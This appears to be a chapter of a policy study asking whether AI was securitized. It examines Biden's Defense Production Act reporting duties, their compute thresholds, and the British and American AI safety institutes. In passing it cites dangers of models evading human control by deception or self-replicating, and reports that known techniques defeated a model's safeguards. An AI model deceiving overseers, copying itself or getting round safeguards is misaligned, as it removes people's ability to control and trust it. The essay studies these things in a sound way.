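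Hobson and Corry also worry that if governments may take exceptional measures against the mere possibility of harm, it is hard to say where they should stop. This concern builds on Corry's earlier distinction between securitization and riskification. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention might make it easy to destroy civilisation. In their view, his reasoning leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

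Miotti's plan is open to both objections. The United States and Britain would act first, and an international laboratory would then hold the sole right to build the most powerful technology. He expects the laboratory to provide democratic oversight and share the benefits, but states under sanctions might disagree. Watching a few large data centres is far less intrusive than watching everyone, but Miotti accepts that better algorithms will make models more powerful at any given amount of computation, so regulators might have to lower the cap and watch more computers each year. OpenAI's leaders raised the same problem when they argued against trying to stop superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

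Hobson and Corry do not weigh these dangers against extinction itself. Someone who thought there was a substantial chance of extinction might accept an unfair arrangement as the lesser evil. Their argument is a better reason to ask who would hold the new powers than to reject every strong measure.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the organisers of the March 2023 letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This went further than the pause proposed in 2023 because it had no set end date. It was also unusual for an emergency measure because it would have made developers wait for public consent, which leaders who invoke an emergency usually want to act without. Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026.

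Neither call led to a government ban. The United States began in 2026 to review models before their release, and companies paused some of their own work, but a company can still build a more powerful system after complying with a review or ending its own pause.

### Does rejection mean that securitization failed?

Read strictly, the 1998 book requires emergency action and broken rules for securitization to succeed. By that standard, there is a strong but not conclusive argument that the attempt to securitize AI failed. A moratorium by order and a compute cap were the proposals that would most clearly have broken rules, and neither came near adoption. However, a government could reject these proposals and still take an extraordinary measure of its own choosing.

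On the looser reading, the claim of an existential threat only has to win enough acceptance to give leaders a platform from which they could justify emergency measures. A government might have such a platform and never use it, so non-adoption does not show that there was none. There is some evidence that the public was receptive. Miotti cites polls in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog". But campaigners were behind these polls, and people who want AI to slow down do not necessarily accept rule by emergency order. In the Senate, the popular proposal was a licensing agency, which is an ordinary measure, and none of the senators who spoke about the pause visibly supported it. That counts against there having been a platform, at least in Congress in May 2023.

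The reasons for rejecting these measures are better evidence than the rejections of whether decision-makers accepted the threat. Senators worried about competitors and enforcement, while UN member states worried about cost. People who believe their survival is at stake do not usually refuse protection because a new organisation would be expensive. They might well refuse a remedy they expected to fail, however, since Salter distinguishes accepting a threat from accepting a leader's proposed response to it.

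The proposals that governments refused were mostly what Floyd calls securitizing requests, rather than securitizing moves. No president or prime minister demanded a moratorium and failed to get one, so a leader who tried might have succeeded.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which challenges the assumption that strong measures would have broken rules. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not delay preventing grave harm merely because the science is uncertain, and on the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. If they are right, a government that imposed strict limits on AI would be fulfilling a legal duty that governments declining to act would be breaching. The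 argument is contestable, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal scope. Even if the duty exists, a government would have to show that a particular ban was a lawful way to fulfil it.

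## Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act

The first binding duty that the US government placed on developers of frontier models after the 2023 warnings was a duty to report. President Joe Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The duty was fairly ordinary and demanded far less of developers than a pause or a licence would have, since they could still build what they liked. The legal powers Biden used were less ordinary. He took his authority from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War, and relied on a declared national emergency for a companion measure on cloud computing.

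### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. Most of the text deals with other matters, such as workers, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

The reporting duties applied first to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", what the order calls potential dual-use foundation models. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and is useful in many settings. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological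 or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards for users.

These companies had to keep the government informed about three subjects:

1. **Training.** They had to report any current or planned training of such a model, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
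2. **Model weights.** These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Companies had to say who owned and held the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
3. **Test results.** Companies had to disclose how a model performed in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what they had done to make it safer.

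The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to include in their reports the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself or spread. In May, Altman had suggested to the Senate that a model should have to pass a test for self-copying before release. The order only required a company to report any results it had, so until the guidance was written, a company that had never run the test apparently had nothing to disclose about it.

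The second duty applied to individuals and organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, even if they trained no models themselves. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

### GPT-4, Grok-3 and the threshold

Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to be reported, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, interim thresholds applied. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A cluster had to be reported if its machines stood in a single data centre, shared a very fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

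Published estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. The estimate for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 4.6 × 10^26, or 4.6 times the threshold, so it would have been subject to reporting. These estimates are uncertain, but GPT-4's true figure would have to be more than five times the estimate, or Grok-3's less than a quarter of it, to change either result.

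The model that had prompted the March letter was therefore well below the reporting threshold. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a more detailed rule proposed in the Federal Register, Commerce said that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The order was aimed at the next generation of models, and it applied before they were built, because companies had to report plans as well as finished models. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, but it must have planned the model while the order was in force.

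The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, probably because a small specialised model might help someone make a pathogen even if it could do little else. A model trained mostly on gene or protein sequences with as much computation as GPT-4 would have exceeded this threshold 200 times over.

The reporting threshold for clusters fits the general threshold for models. A cluster running at its full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take several weeks. The government could have used the register of clusters to see who was able to train a reportable model fairly quickly, even if they had announced no plan to do so.

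### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, modelling many of its provisions on Second World War laws. Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that the act originally had seven parts, called titles. Some let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit. Congress let those titles lapse in 1953, and three remain.

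Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract and fulfil it before its other orders. Officials do this by attaching a priority rating and a delivery date to a purchase, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides money, through loans, purchases and subsidies, to companies that expand the supply of something the country needs for its defense.

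Biden's order relied on section 705, one of the general provisions in Title VII. The section lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect their records and property, and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

A Title I order requires a company to make or deliver something, perhaps at the expense of earlier customers, while section 705 only requires it to answer questions. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce stop a training run because of the answers it received. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, stresses this difference in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*. When the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the DPA against Anthropic, probably under Title I, he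 called it "an enormous escalation" from what Biden had done.

Title I is the part of the law that the government uses most routinely. The Defense Department has said it places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, most of them for ordinary military supplies. Civilian agencies use it too, mainly after disasters. Levin reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes, for needs such as housing and power system repairs. In April 2020 the health department used Title I to contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, and in 2022 the Biden administration used it during a shortage of infant formula. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act* describes the power to allocate materials as less frequently used.

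The use of Title III has varied more. Levin found no sign that anyone invoked it between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress gave the fund that pays for these projects about $952 million in the ten fiscal years to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the next six.

Under Title VII, Commerce regularly surveys industries at the request of the armed forces, NASA and other agencies. The surveys usually cover employment, suppliers, finances and research. Commerce conducts them often enough to hold a standing clearance for them under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It planned to collect the AI reports under the same clearance, and thought the extra work was too small to require changing it.

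The term "wartime statute" is therefore accurate about the DPA's origins but rather misleading about its present use. Congress has also widened the law's definition of "national defense", which in 1950 covered little beyond the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid. It later added energy production and space, then emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Most of the law, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it, which it had done at least 53 times by June 2025. The DPA supports de Londras's point that security measures can last. After seventy years, it is hard to say whether such a law is still an emergency power or has become part of ordinary government.

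### From the first survey to repeal

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that the tests still had no common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told him that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The DPA forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned.

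On 11 September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports. A developer would have to notify the department by email if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A developer that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

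The proposal would have tripled the network speed at which a cluster became reportable and created a separate survey for models trained on biological data. Besides training, weights and test results, companies would have had to answer questions about anything else concerning the safety and reliability of their models, or risks to national security. Commerce attributed this addition to section 4.2 of the order, although the section lists only the first three subjects. The addition is probably minor, but it would have let officials ask about nearly anything.

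Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them rich, and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note from the law firm Hinckley Allen, warned that companies that refused to report could face civil and criminal penalties.

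The public had until 11 October to comment. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked the order along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Commerce had not yet issued a final rule, so quarterly reporting never began.

The repeal is weak evidence about whether the measure had been extraordinary, since a president can cancel an emergency order as easily as a routine one. It does show that the reporting duty had little protection, because Biden had created it without a vote in Congress and his successor could end it the same way. If Biden had meant the order as a securitizing move, it failed to convince one audience, the new president.

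### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The rest of section 4.2 concerns foreigners who rent American computing power and has a different legal basis. In The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a message to Congress on the day of the order, Biden reported that these provisions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law lets a president restrict economic dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Presidents use it mainly for sanctions.

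Biden extended an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, rather than declaring a new one over AI. Obama and Trump had each broadened it since. In his message, Biden used the words IEEPA requires, describing malicious cyber activity as a continuing "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy and economy.

The order told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined those models, the threshold was 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign firms that resold American computing power would have to supply the same information, and American companies would have to cut off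 any reseller that refused.

Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. This duty extended beyond AI and would have covered, for example, a foreign shopkeeper renting space for a website, unless Commerce granted an exemption. Commerce had a draft rule by the end of January 2024.

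Banks have carried out similar checks on their customers for decades under ordinary anti-money-laundering laws, so Congress could have created this duty through normal legislation too. It is still the part of section 4.2 that can best be described as an emergency measure, because it relies on IEEPA, which gives a president no power without a declared emergency. Section 705 of the DPA can be used at any time. However, dozens of such emergencies were in force in 2023, some decades old, and presidents renew most of them each year with little public attention.

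### A misuse of the statute?

Critics objected more to the law Biden had used to obtain the reports than to the reports themselves. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, called the DPA "a Cold War–era law" meant to ensure the nation's defense. It contrasted that purpose with the concerns it said had driven the order, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

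The contrast is less significant than it appears, because the order's provisions on discrimination and jobs are outside Section 4.2, the part that invokes the DPA. Section 4.2 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which fit reasonably well under "homeland security" and "critical infrastructure", two terms that Congress put in the definition of national defense.

It is less clear whether the safety testing of a commercial product counts as information about the country's industrial base. Commerce argued that it does. It reasoned that arms manufacturers already put AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, and would want to use the most advanced models too. An unreliable model could then cause a deadly accident, and an enemy could disable a poorly secured one. Commerce also wanted to know whether it had to "stimulate development" of such models to keep American industry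 competitive. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify questioning the maker of almost anything the armed forces might buy. No court ruled on it before the order was revoked.

Other critics see the AI order as part of a wider abuse. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Recent events partly support him. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a decision to fund petroleum production and refining under Title III and to waive statutory requirements to move faster. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was going to a pipeline that would carry natural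 gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

This criticism could support either classification of the AI order. If presidents stretch the DPA to cover pipelines and baby formula, using it for AI doesn't show that they saw AI as exceptional. But if the critics are right that Biden exceeded his legal authority, the order comes closer to the rule-breaking that the 1998 book requires. On balance, the legal case for section 4.2 looks strong enough to treat it as stretching the DPA rather than violating it.

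### The argument that such duties are normal politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a duty like this one fits within normal politics. They studied 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, CNN, and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, including "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

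The aim was to separate normal politics from two kinds of securitization. Threat-based securitization identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, while risk-based securitization resembles Corry's riskification.

In a study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, "risk" made up 42.24% of the codings in Biden's order, "regulation" 20.32% and "militarization" only 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% and "regulation" 3.34%, and they counted 696 references to China. They conclude that the order was mainly risk-based and the commission's report threat-based, and suggest that the difference reflects the institutions' different purposes.

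The figures are good evidence about the tone of the order as a whole, but much weaker evidence about section 4.2. The reporting duties take up about three of the order's 36 pages in the official print. A word count of those pages alone might look more military, since they invoke the national defense and require Commerce to consult the Pentagon and the head of national intelligence. Word counts also give every passage the same weight, even though the single clause that invokes the DPA created a legal obligation while the long passages on responsible innovation mostly state principles.

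The argument about normal politics does not depend on the counting. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that companies in medicine and aviation, which nobody has securitized, routinely give regulators this kind of information. The comparison is a good one. Reports of side effects and crashes come after something has gone wrong, whereas the AI order covered plans, but US drug companies must also submit their plans and safety data before they may test a new drug on people. The order was milder than this rule, because AI developers did not have to wait for permission.

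The comparison with drug and aircraft companies is weaker on the source of legal authority. Those companies report under statutes written for their industries. Congress had passed no such statute for frontier models, so Biden used one written for national defense. A reporting duty can be normal in content and still have an unusual legal basis. The study allows for this, since it says the order presents AI as exceptional by treating it differently from other risks and by describing the danger as one to national security. It argues from medicine and aviation that such a duty does not *need* securitization, which leaves open whether Biden used it.

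Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think that normal politics would probably not be enough for the government to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability, and that securitization would have to come first. Section 4.2 provided for some of this. The reports amounted to a partial register of the largest models and clusters, and quarterly updates would have allowed the government to monitor them. Control seems the most important of the three, but Commerce gained none over what companies trained or released.

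### An emergency law applied to a new subject

Floyd's legal definition leads to a different answer, because its third branch covers existing emergency law applied to a new issue. The cloud provisions fit this description almost exactly. Biden applied a statute that works only in an emergency, and an emergency declared over hacking, to the training of AI models.

Whether the reporting duty on AI developers counts as an extraordinary measure depends on whether the DPA is an emergency law. Congress wrote the DPA for a war and has never made most of it permanent, which suggests that it is. Yet section 705 requires no declaration of emergency, and Commerce uses it for routine surveys, so a reader who emphasises current practice could reasonably decide that the duty doesn't count. Commerce had also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier, so the subject was not entirely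 new to it. Read literally, the third branch probably covers the duty, but only just.

Floyd's other two branches suggest normal policy, since Congress passed no new law for Biden and he received no new emergency powers. Salter might hesitate to agree, because no president had used the DPA to demand safety tests from AI companies before. But a quarterly email to Commerce is much less extreme than his example of Guantanamo Bay.

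Biden acted quickly and alone, as Roe's account of securitization would predict. Commerce sent out its survey 88 days after he signed the order and did not ask for comments on the quarterly version until eight months later. But American presidents make much ordinary policy by executive order, and Commerce then followed the usual steps for a new regulation. It is also hard to name a right that the order overrode. Companies had to reveal trade secrets to officials, but the officials had to keep them confidential, and American law has long allowed agencies to demand business records on similar terms.

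### National defense or the survival of humanity?

The order came five months after the statement on extinction and covers some of what many signatories feared, such as a model that evades human control by deception or copies itself and spreads. But the order aims to protect the United States. Section 4.2 requires reports to secure reliable AI "for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure", and does not state that such a model could end humanity. The definition of a dual-use model refers to national security, the national economy and national public health. Biden cited "our security, economy, and society" in explaining why the government had to move fast.

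The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal mentioned self-replication and biological weapons, but gave much more space to the usefulness of AI in military equipment. A press release from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed misuse by foreign adversaries among the dangers and "furthering America's technological leadership" among the aims.

Officials may have had a wider danger in mind and still written this way, because the DPA serves only the national defense. A president who wanted to use it to protect all of humanity would have had to call that national defense. Buchanan's remark about the public suggests that the legal text left out some motives. But Floyd's revised theory depends on the justification an actor gives, and the justification for section 4.2 was a threat to the nation. By that standard, Biden may have securitized AI as a danger to the United States, but this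 part of his order did not securitize it as a danger to humanity.

The distinction matters less if the same measure can serve both purposes, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue it can. A state that makes its developers guard against biological weapons only for its own safety also makes a pandemic less likely elsewhere. Reports on self-replication could have helped in the same way if any company had found something alarming. But Commerce also wanted to use the reports to check whether the arms industry was getting the advanced models it needed and, if not, to encourage their development. A government worried mainly about extinction would have less reason to do that.

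## Government AI safety institutes

Trump's repeal of Biden's order ended the reporting duties but not the government body that was testing AI models. Britain announced an AI safety institute in late October 2023, and the United States followed within days. Both institutes still exist under other names and look for dangerous abilities in frontier models, often before the public can use them. Neither has the legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release, so in most respects they are ordinary government research bodies, though the British one started in an unusual way.

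### A start-up inside the British government

In April 2023 Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's vaccines during the Covid pandemic. Ministers had therefore modelled the taskforce on a body created in an emergency.

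By September Hogarth's team was now called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and described itself as "a start-up inside government". It argued that a neutral third party had to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, among the team's advisers.

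Hogarth's team found that its hardest task was persuading leading researchers to work for the government, because AI companies offered far more money and prestige, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Still, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* says that by May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers and the institute had announced an office in San Francisco. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than private companies pay. They cite the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule that departments hire officials through open competition, as saying it supported "urgent and specialist recruitment".

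Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and he launched it a week later at the Bletchley summit. That day Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained the change to a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). Parliament did not vote on the change, because a minister can set up a unit inside a department without a statute. The institute kept the safety research, but *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the department kept the taskforce's other work, which was finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities. The original £100 million was therefore partly industrial policy.

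The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, still describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That implies about $80 million a year. In October 2026 ministers promised a further £120 million as part of the annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

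### The American institute

The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Like the British institute, it was not created by statute. It continued after Biden's order ended because Commerce had created it as part of an existing agency.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. They were memoranda of understanding, and the institute had no power to demand the same from a company that refused to sign.

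NIST soon announced a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes published their results in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The American institute reported that publicly known techniques defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The two institutes could only tell Anthropic and, later, the public, whereas a drug regulator might well have delayed a product over a comparable finding.

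In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Testing continued under voluntary agreements. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing, but that proposed budget cuts and staff departures had raised doubts about how much NIST could do.

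The center received a third name in 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changed no statute and imposed no obligations on private parties.

The center has also struggled to keep a leader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director to run it temporarily. In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The center has a part in the administration's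 2026 system for reviewing models before release, so the move would give the president's staff more direct control over testing.

### Access by consent

The British institute also depends on agreements with companies. In 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised the taskforce "deep model access", which would let its researchers examine a model more closely than an ordinary customer can. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the tests that followed found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also stress that the institute has no legal power to compel companies and relies on their goodwill.

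In September 2026 that goodwill looked fragile. The institute said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's new model, Mythos 5.1. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access", including at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* gives both his account and Politico's.

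On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported his warning that a country reliant on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Politico was right, an informal request from Washington was enough to shut out an ally's testers, and Britain had no law it could use to challenge that.

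### The international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In November 2024 the US departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They agreed to share research and develop common ways of testing models.

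The network has no inspectors and no founding treaty, so it is far weaker than the AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that OpenAI's leaders had proposed. Each member must arrange its own access to models. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

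### Proposals for a statutory footing

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, said in November 2024 that he would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later Parliament had still not passed such a law. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but most of the measures announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) were things ministers would explore. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

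In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It proposed a regulator that could pause dangerous training, forbid a release or suspend a service. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would therefore still be unable to block a release, even if ministers accepted the plan in full.

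A bill from the US House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. A statute would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the center or change its purpose. Congress routinely creates offices through legislation, so this would not be an emergency measure.

### Speed and spies, but no power to compel

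The argument that the British institute was an extraordinary measure rests on how ministers built it. Less than five months after Hogarth's appointment, they had turned a taskforce modelled on a pandemic body and answerable to the prime minister into a permanent institution, without a vote in Parliament. The head of an intelligence agency was advising it. The speed fits Roe's account of extraordinary measures, and Floyd's legal definition covers a state that uses its security agencies to deal with a new issue.

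Neither point is strong evidence of extraordinary measures. Parliament does not normally vote on a new research unit, so ministers did not skip a step by moving quickly. Keast-Butler's seat on an advisory board may satisfy Floyd's definition if read literally, but advice from a spy chief is very different from using an intelligence agency's powers against a company. The urgent hiring probably came closest to bending a rule, but British law already allows exceptions to open competition, and hiring a programmer quickly seems unlikely to harm anyone's rights.

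The budgets also suggest normal policy. The £100 million was a lot for safety research in 2023, but it was ordinary public spending, and the 2026 increase came in a regular budget. The American center's $10 million a year is far less than the funding for Defense Production Act projects, which averaged more than $700 million a year in the six fiscal years after 2019. A government that thought national survival depended on testing AI models would presumably spend more on it.

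Voluntary testing may become hard to refuse once every leading company takes part, as someone who shares Huysmans's interest in small, routine practices might argue. A developer that stayed out could look reckless and might worry about how the government would treat it. This argument has some merit, but the dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows that a company could release a major model without giving the British testers access, apparently without legal penalty.

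Floyd's revised theory gives a different result because it does not require extraordinary measures. Sunak warned about losing control of AI and announced the institute in the same speech, which comes very close to naming a threat, acting on it and citing it as the reason. If he and his officials saw this as security policy, the institute may be the best example of a government securitizing AI as a danger to humanity by ordinary means. However, the £100 million came a month before the statement on extinction and was partly meant for other purposes, so the warnings probably explain the taskforce's turn to safety better than its creation.

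### From "safety" to "security"

In November 2023 the institute's mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute*. In her foreword to the founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She used the comparison for a surprise of humanity's own making, whereas people usually invoke Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, to warn that a rival is ahead.

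Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would become founding principles of British policy on AI. He also gave the institute a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

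Most of these dangers are smaller than the one in the 2023 framing, and several, including fraud, are not existential. The referent object in the government's public case (what it said needed protection) had also narrowed from humanity to Britain and its citizens. In the terms of the 1998 theory, the government's claim therefore became weaker, even though the institute had adopted the word "security", which sounds graver than "safety".

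The work itself may have changed less. Kyle insisted that it "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. If so, the renaming fails Salter's test, which doesn't count an existing policy under a more alarming name. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, disagreed. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. That could be a real change, although the presence of GCHQ's director in 2023 suggests that the security agencies were interested from the start.

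The American center shifted its focus towards national rivalry, though its name does not include "security". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current tasks, which include assessing adversaries' AI systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its examples of dangers to test for are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control. This is the national security framing that Sears expected to prevail, with a rival country as one of the main dangers.

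The referent object can also depend on the document. Miotti's group, Control AI, drafted a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage "the security of the United Kingdom". Miotti had justified his 2023 plan by the risk of human extinction. His group probably still worries about the rest of the world, and may have found national security easier to put into a British statute.

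By late 2026 the British institute was again warning about loss of control. Its directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an agreement among the G20 countries, but he did not give the institute power to compel access.

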